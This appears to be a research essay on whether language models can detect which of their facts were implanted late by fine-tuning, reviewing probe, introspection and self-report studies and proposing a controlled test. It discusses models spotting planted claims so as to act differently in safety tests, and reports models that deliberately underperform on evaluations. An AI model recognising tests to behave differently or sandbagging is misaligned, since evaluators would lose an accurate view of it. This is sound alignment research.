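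The low rate of planted facts offers less protection in a safety test. Suppose a model knows that researchers plant claims about unmonitored servers, and initially gives such a claim a 10% chance of being planted. A flag from the 90% detector would raise this to 50%. That could make the model behave cautiously, even though the same flag on a fact about baking would mean very little.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest looking for ways to make an implanted belief look as if the model learned it long ago. Further training on mixed data might help, since it reduced the accuracy of their probes to about 63%. If the model's own detector were also right only 63% of the time on both early and late facts, a flag would multiply the odds that a fact was learned late by only 1.7, raising a 10% suspicion to about 16%.

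## Can a model say which of its facts were learned late?

Researchers can train a model to identify when it learned a name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two sets of 8,000 aliases, one set after the other. They then used 80% of the aliases to train it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A for the first stage and B for the second. On the other 3,200 aliases, the model answered correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

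The model could not have memorized the letters for aliases that the extra training left out. It must have learned a rule that connects each letter to some feature of its own processing that differs between early and late aliases. The training-order signal can therefore affect a model's output.

But the extra training may have built the connection. It resembles fitting a linear probe on the same 12,800 labelled names, except that it adjusts the model's own weights. A model that had never used the signal could learn to use it this way. The letters A and B also meant nothing until the researchers assigned them, so this question can't test what the model knew beforehand. Testing that would require asking the model in ordinary words, before any extra training, whether it learned about an alias early or recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether models can access the information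 without explicit training.

### How much one answer reveals

If early and late names are equally common and the model is equally accurate on both, one answer with accuracy p carries this much information about the stage:

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

One bit would be enough to determine whether a fact was learned late, and zero bits would be no better than a coin flip. The table gives the formula's results for the study's approximate accuracies.

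| Measurement | Accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a name | 90% | 0.53 |
| Trained answer about a name | 80% | 0.28 |
| Probe on a name, after 30 epochs of mixed training | 63% | 0.05 |
| Probe on a single training question | 60% | 0.03 |

The trained answers carry about half as much information as the best probes, possibly because the extra training changed the weights and disturbed the trace it was meant to reveal.

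The last row is the closest comparison for a planted claim like the 450°F oven temperature. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model to report the training stage of a name, not of a single fact. If a model learned to report the stage of single facts as accurately as the probe detects it, each answer would carry about a tenth as much information as an answer about a name.

Answers about a group can be far more reliable than answers about single names. Suppose an auditor asks about 11 names from the same stage and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, a model that is right 80% of the time on single names gets the group right about 99% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time gets it right about 75% of the time.

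### What models reveal without extra training

Slocum and colleagues ran some tests that bear on this question, though they didn't ask models when they had learned a fact. In one, they used a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told models to answer according to what they really believed, using common sense and first principles. Models with a claim implanted through SDF believed it only slightly less under this instruction, while models that had the claim only from a prompt abandoned it much more often.

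The second result shows that models can follow the instruction when their older knowledge is intact. This makes the first result more informative, because the SDF models didn't simply ignore the instruction. If they had been able to identify their late knowledge and set it aside, their belief should have dropped sharply.

However, a model could have a usable record of which facts it learned late and still fail this test. It would also have to connect the word "finetuned" with that record, recognize that the question concerns a fact marked as late, and have another answer available. SDF may have removed that other answer, since truth probes usually classified the displaced answer as false, so a model might correctly identify 450°F as learned late and still have no better answer to give.

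Passing the test would also be ambiguous, because a model can follow the instruction to use common sense by rejecting whatever sounds implausible. If it returned to 350°F, it might have recognized that the other temperature was strange without any sense of when it had learned it. The prompt would be more useful if researchers also tried it on true implanted facts and on unremarkable facts from pretraining. A model that judged facts by where they came from would doubt the true implanted facts and keep the ones from pretraining.

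In another test, the researchers put a public article that fully described SDF in the system prompt of models that already held implanted beliefs. The models' belief in the claims did not fall. They may have had no record of their recent training, or they may not have applied the article to themselves.

As described earlier, some models named the implanted claim when asked what false information they had recently learned, but they named it about as often when asked about true information. In a published example about the drug Relyvrio, the model said it was hard to pinpoint specific false facts, then listed fields where inaccuracies are common. It mentioned Relyvrio under medical research and computer chips under technology. The answer looks more like a general guess, filled in with a subject the model readily produces, than a memory of training.

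The researchers had more success drawing out the planted claim with other questions. When they asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named it. This question matched the planted documents, which often describe the claim as surprising. A second model could also help identify the claim over a four-turn conversation. An auditor may find these methods useful, but neither requires the model to know when it learned anything.

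### Judging the documents

The ratings of document realism test a different ability. The original Llama model often rated the documents about a claim as nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. After training on them, the model rated them as more realistic. For some claims, including one about a vote on abortion in Kansas and one about the approval of a drug, it rated them as more realistic than ordinary web text.

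Training on the documents seems to have made them look normal to the model, perhaps because it now treated the claim as true or could predict such text more easily. This is close to the opposite of what memory of the source would produce, since a model that remembered learning a claim from machine-written documents might be expected to recognize more of them as machine-written.

The ratings do not rule out a hidden record of what the model trained on. The researchers asked about the style of a text in front of the model, and a model might remember a text and also consider it realistic. To test memory, they could mix training documents with new ones that the same generator wrote about the same claim, then ask the model which ones it had trained on. The model could not use style or subject to tell them apart.

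Extra editing of the documents barely changed how synthetic the original Llama model rated them. The SDF models rated the edited documents as slightly more realistic, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as more synthetic, so a realism rating depends on the judge as well as the text.

### Models can describe some learned behaviours

Models can sometimes describe habits they learned in fine-tuning, even without training on self-description. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices, without including any description of it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) recounts that the models could later state the policies they had learned. A model trained on insecure code, for example, could say "The code I write is insecure",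 according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes another experiment, from 2025, that used preferences nobody could guess. The researchers drew five random numbers between −100 and 100 to set how strongly a simulated decision-maker valued different attributes of its options. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 choices based on such numbers, without showing them the numbers. When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Training on accurate self-reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 in new domains.

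These models learned the behaviour late, but they can describe it without remembering their training, because the description only has to match what they do now. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out, in connection with a related study, that a model could succeed by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then describing that answer. A model that would choose the risky option can call itself risk-seeking whether it acquired the habit in pretraining or an hour ago.

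Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, provide evidence that a very small change to a model can produce behavioral self-awareness. They induced it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the lowest possible rank, and reproduced nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect by adding a single vector to the activations. Adding a vector gives the model no record of training to draw on, so any accurate self-description that results must come from the model's current state. They also found separate representations for different tasks, which is evidence against a general ability to answer any question about training.

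Sometimes accurate reports emerge only after a lot of fine-tuning. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that sustained training on a decision task can make models report their learned preferences accurately, without being trained to report them. During training, the representation of the preferences moved to earlier layers. This fits the hypothesis that a model can report a preference only if the preference is represented where the model's existing mechanisms for verbalizing information can use it. The training-order signal was strongest in the upper half of Llama-3.2-1B's layers, so it may arise too late in the computation for these mechanisms to use without extra training.

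### Teaching models to report what fine-tuning changed

Researchers have also trained models to describe what fine-tuning taught them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret code. They then trained one LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these versions to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100, the adapter raised the average score for answers from 1.21 to 4.76 on a five-point scale.

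Each version in a second set had trained on 100 news stories about one event, and another adapter learned to give the headline behind the stories, though the headline never appeared in them. Giving the headline is closer to reporting a fact learned late than to describing a habit. But the topic adapter was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa, so neither had learned a general way to identify what a model had recently been trained on.

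These versions differ from the original model only through fine-tuning, so an adapter can succeed by detecting what is unusual compared with the original, without placing two learned facts in order. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing order. The researchers planted each of two unwanted behaviours either before or after training an adapter to report other behaviours. With the adapter, models reported the two behaviours in 22 and 26% of answers when they were planted after this training, and in 8 and 10% when they were planted before it. Without an adapter, both were zero.

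Like the activation oracles built from models that already had a quirk, the adapter may have learned to treat the older behaviour as normal. This would bias its reports towards recent changes, but the reference point comes from outside the model's ordinary training. A model that simply answers questions has no comparable set of earlier versions to learn from.

Larger models reported their behaviours more accurately, but only with an adapter. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports on held-out behaviours rose from 38% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

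The adapters also gave false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues found that two models that deliberately underperform on tests reported doing so in 33% of answers, while similar models without this behaviour reported it in 16%. Interpreting a trained report requires this kind of comparison.

### When behaviour changes but reports don't follow

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at naming what it has learned. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. Agarwal trained one version to imitate recipes in which these ingredients had been replaced, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for leaving them out. Neither method included a statement of the rule. Agarwal then tested the models on 100 new dishes.

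| Test | Original model | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose ingredients without any of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Named at least one banned ingredient that a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The models had learned to avoid the words in their answers, even when the question was about a chef or the banned ingredients themselves. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its restrictions did not help. These examples were about 2% of the training data, and far fewer than the thousands used to teach models to report stages or hidden topics.

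But the models still had some access to their habits. When Agarwal asked which ingredients they would personally use, their answers predicted the contents of their own recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient gave 77.4%, and the best probe reached 83.8%. A model can answer the ingredient question by starting to choose ingredients as it would for a recipe, but to list its restrictions it has to describe that habit.

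In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) question how much of a correct self-description is about the model itself. They tested 12 model configurations from six companies on nine evaluations of behaviour, including flattery, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. For each situation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour and compared this rate with several predictions. The table gives the average correlations.

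| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

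Questions about AI agents in general worked at least as well as questions about the model itself. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, because models understated their harmful behaviour. Frontier models were no better at identifying their own tendencies, though the test can't rule out a small improvement.

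The random-preference experiment had a better result, probably because intensive fine-tuning on a narrow task gave the model strong and unusual preferences. Most of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations concern tendencies that developers never trained the model to express as a rate. A general theory of AI assistants can help a model estimate those tendencies, but not preferences drawn at random. Similarly, knowing that assistants usually learn facts in pretraining and manners in fine-tuning would help a model answer many questions about its training, but not the question of when it learned a particular fact.

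### Why a date is harder to work out than a habit

Self-simulation can reveal a model's habits because they affect what it would do, but it may not reveal when the model learned a fact. Two models could learn the same two facts in opposite orders and end up answering every question about them identically. Even if each model simulated its own answers perfectly, the simulations would not show which fact it learned first. To report the order, a model needs an additional trace of it, such as the one Krasheninnikov's probes detect.

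In another respect, saying when it learned a name may be easier for a model than describing one of its habits. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents how often a model behaves in some way across many situations, which would make that frequency hard to report. The training-order signal for a name is available each time the model processes that name, so a little training may be enough for the model to use that signal in its answers.

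Dates also avoid a problem with self-report training, which can change the behaviour a model is being trained to report. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models' reports then partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning changed them. Training a model to report that an alias came from stage 1 may weaken the trace of when it was learned, but it can't change the order of the stages.

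Chat models can already report quite well whether an answer came from a document they were given or from their own knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models read a short document, answer a question and then name the source of the answer. A model asked for the capital of France might first read a document that gives the answer, or one about snow, which would leave it to answer "Paris" from memory. Without special training, the models named the expected source on nearly all the selected questions.

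The researchers then copied a model's stored computations for the question and answer from one run into the other. The words stayed the same, but every report switched to match the run the computations came from. Removing or replacing the document after the answer changed none of the reports. The models were therefore using a trace of how they had produced the answer, not checking the document again.

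That trace forms while the model answers and disappears when the conversation ends. The answer "knowledge" also covers everything in the weights, whether the model learned it in the first week of pretraining or the last hour of fine-tuning. The experiment shows that models can report a source from an internal trace, but not whether training leaves a trace they can use in the same way.

### Right answers for other reasons

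A model could often guess correctly which facts it had learned late, even without a usable trace of when it learned them. The easiest clue is implausibility, as with baking a cake at 450°F.

A model can also use an event's date to infer when it learned about the event. If it believes its training data end in 2023, it can infer that it learned about a 2025 event later, or that it doesn't know about the event at all. Slocum and colleagues found that a model's beliefs about what it should know can override what it has learned. They implanted claims about events after Llama's knowledge cutoff. In open-ended questions, the original model declined to answer about half the time because the event was after its cutoff. After SDF on 40,000 documents about the event, it still did so 20% of the time.

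*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes a test with dated facts, such as the US consumer price index for June 2023. The model first has to pick the correct value, then answer a version of the question that also asks whether it knows the value. Comparing the results by date gives two cutoffs, one for what the model knows and one for what it claims to know. If the two differ, a report based on the event date will be wrong for facts dated between them.

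Style may suggest that a claim was learned late even when its content is ordinary. The documents for one implanted claim mention a Dr. Elena Marconi and a hedge fund called Aurelius Capital. A model might recall such details, recognize that they resemble machine-written text and infer that the claim came from fine-tuning. That would be a reasonable inference about the source, but it would fail for late documents written by people and for synthetic documents in pretraining.

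A model may also have learned a standard story about itself. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where small open models got their statements about being an AI. Denials of consciousness were almost absent from their pretraining text but common in the dialogues used to turn one of them into an assistant. Šekrst argues that a model's statement about its own state counts as evidence only if it refers to that model and depends on that state. If a model says it learned a fact in pretraining no matter which fact the user asks about, its answer fails the second condition.

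### A clean test

To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to control which facts a model learns late. They could start with several hundred true facts that are absent from the model's training data, such as details of species that biologists described after that data ended. For each fact, they would write an equally plausible false version and flip a coin to decide which version the model learns. None of the facts should mention a date. The researchers would use one generator to write the same number of documents about each fact, in the same mix of styles.

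A second coin flip would assign each fact to set X or set Y. The test then needs at least three models with the same starting weights:

- **Model A** trains on X and then on Y.
- **Model B** trains on Y and then on X.
- **Model C** trains on neither, but on the same amount of unrelated text.

After training, the researchers would show each model one fact from each set and ask which it learned more recently. They would word the question in several ways, and they would swap the order of the two facts because a model may be biased toward the first option. They would not train any model on this question.

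Reversing the training order makes general clues useless. Suppose the facts in Y sound slightly stranger than those in X, and both models always pick the stranger fact as the one learned later. Model A, which learned Y second, will seem able to tell the order, but model B, which learned Y first, will score as far below chance as model A scores above it. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern.

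| What the answers depend on | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Strangeness, style or other features of the facts | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| A trace of training order | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model C provides a baseline by showing which facts a model would call recent without having trained on them. In Agarwal's study, the original model named an average of about 0.5 banned ingredients per dish as ones it would avoid, although it had not yet learned to avoid any. Anyone who tested only the trained models might have mistaken their lower scores for a small amount of self-knowledge.

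The design doesn't separate lateness from memory strength, because a model will usually remember the later set better. It may call a fact recent just because the answer comes easily. The researchers could look at pairs for which the model is equally accurate and confident about both facts. They could also finish by training on a mix of X and Y, which would bring the two sets closer in familiarity. Krasheninnikov's probes still detected a weak signal for names after such training, but none for single training questions. If a model could still correctly report which facts it learned later, that would be surprising and would need an explanation beyond the known signal.

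Smaller effects take more pairs to detect. Researchers would need about 190 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing at the usual 5% significance level, and about 780 for 55% accuracy. Facts from one training run share the same weights, so repeating the whole procedure with several new assignments would be better than relying on one very large set.

No experiment published in 2026 appears to meet all of these conditions, though existing studies each meet some. Krasheninnikov and colleagues controlled the order of training but trained the model to report it. Slocum's team implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model, but they did so in a single stage and used the facts to test probes for truth. Shenoy and colleagues compared older and newer behaviours, but they used an adapter trained to report behaviours and did not ask about dates.

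If models A and B did report the order correctly, a further experiment could identify the cause. The researchers could copy the training-order component of the activations from a late fact into the model's processing of an early fact, much as Afendulev's team copied stored computations between conversations. If the model then called the early fact recent, and an equally large change in a random direction had no effect, that would show that the model's report depends on the training-order component.
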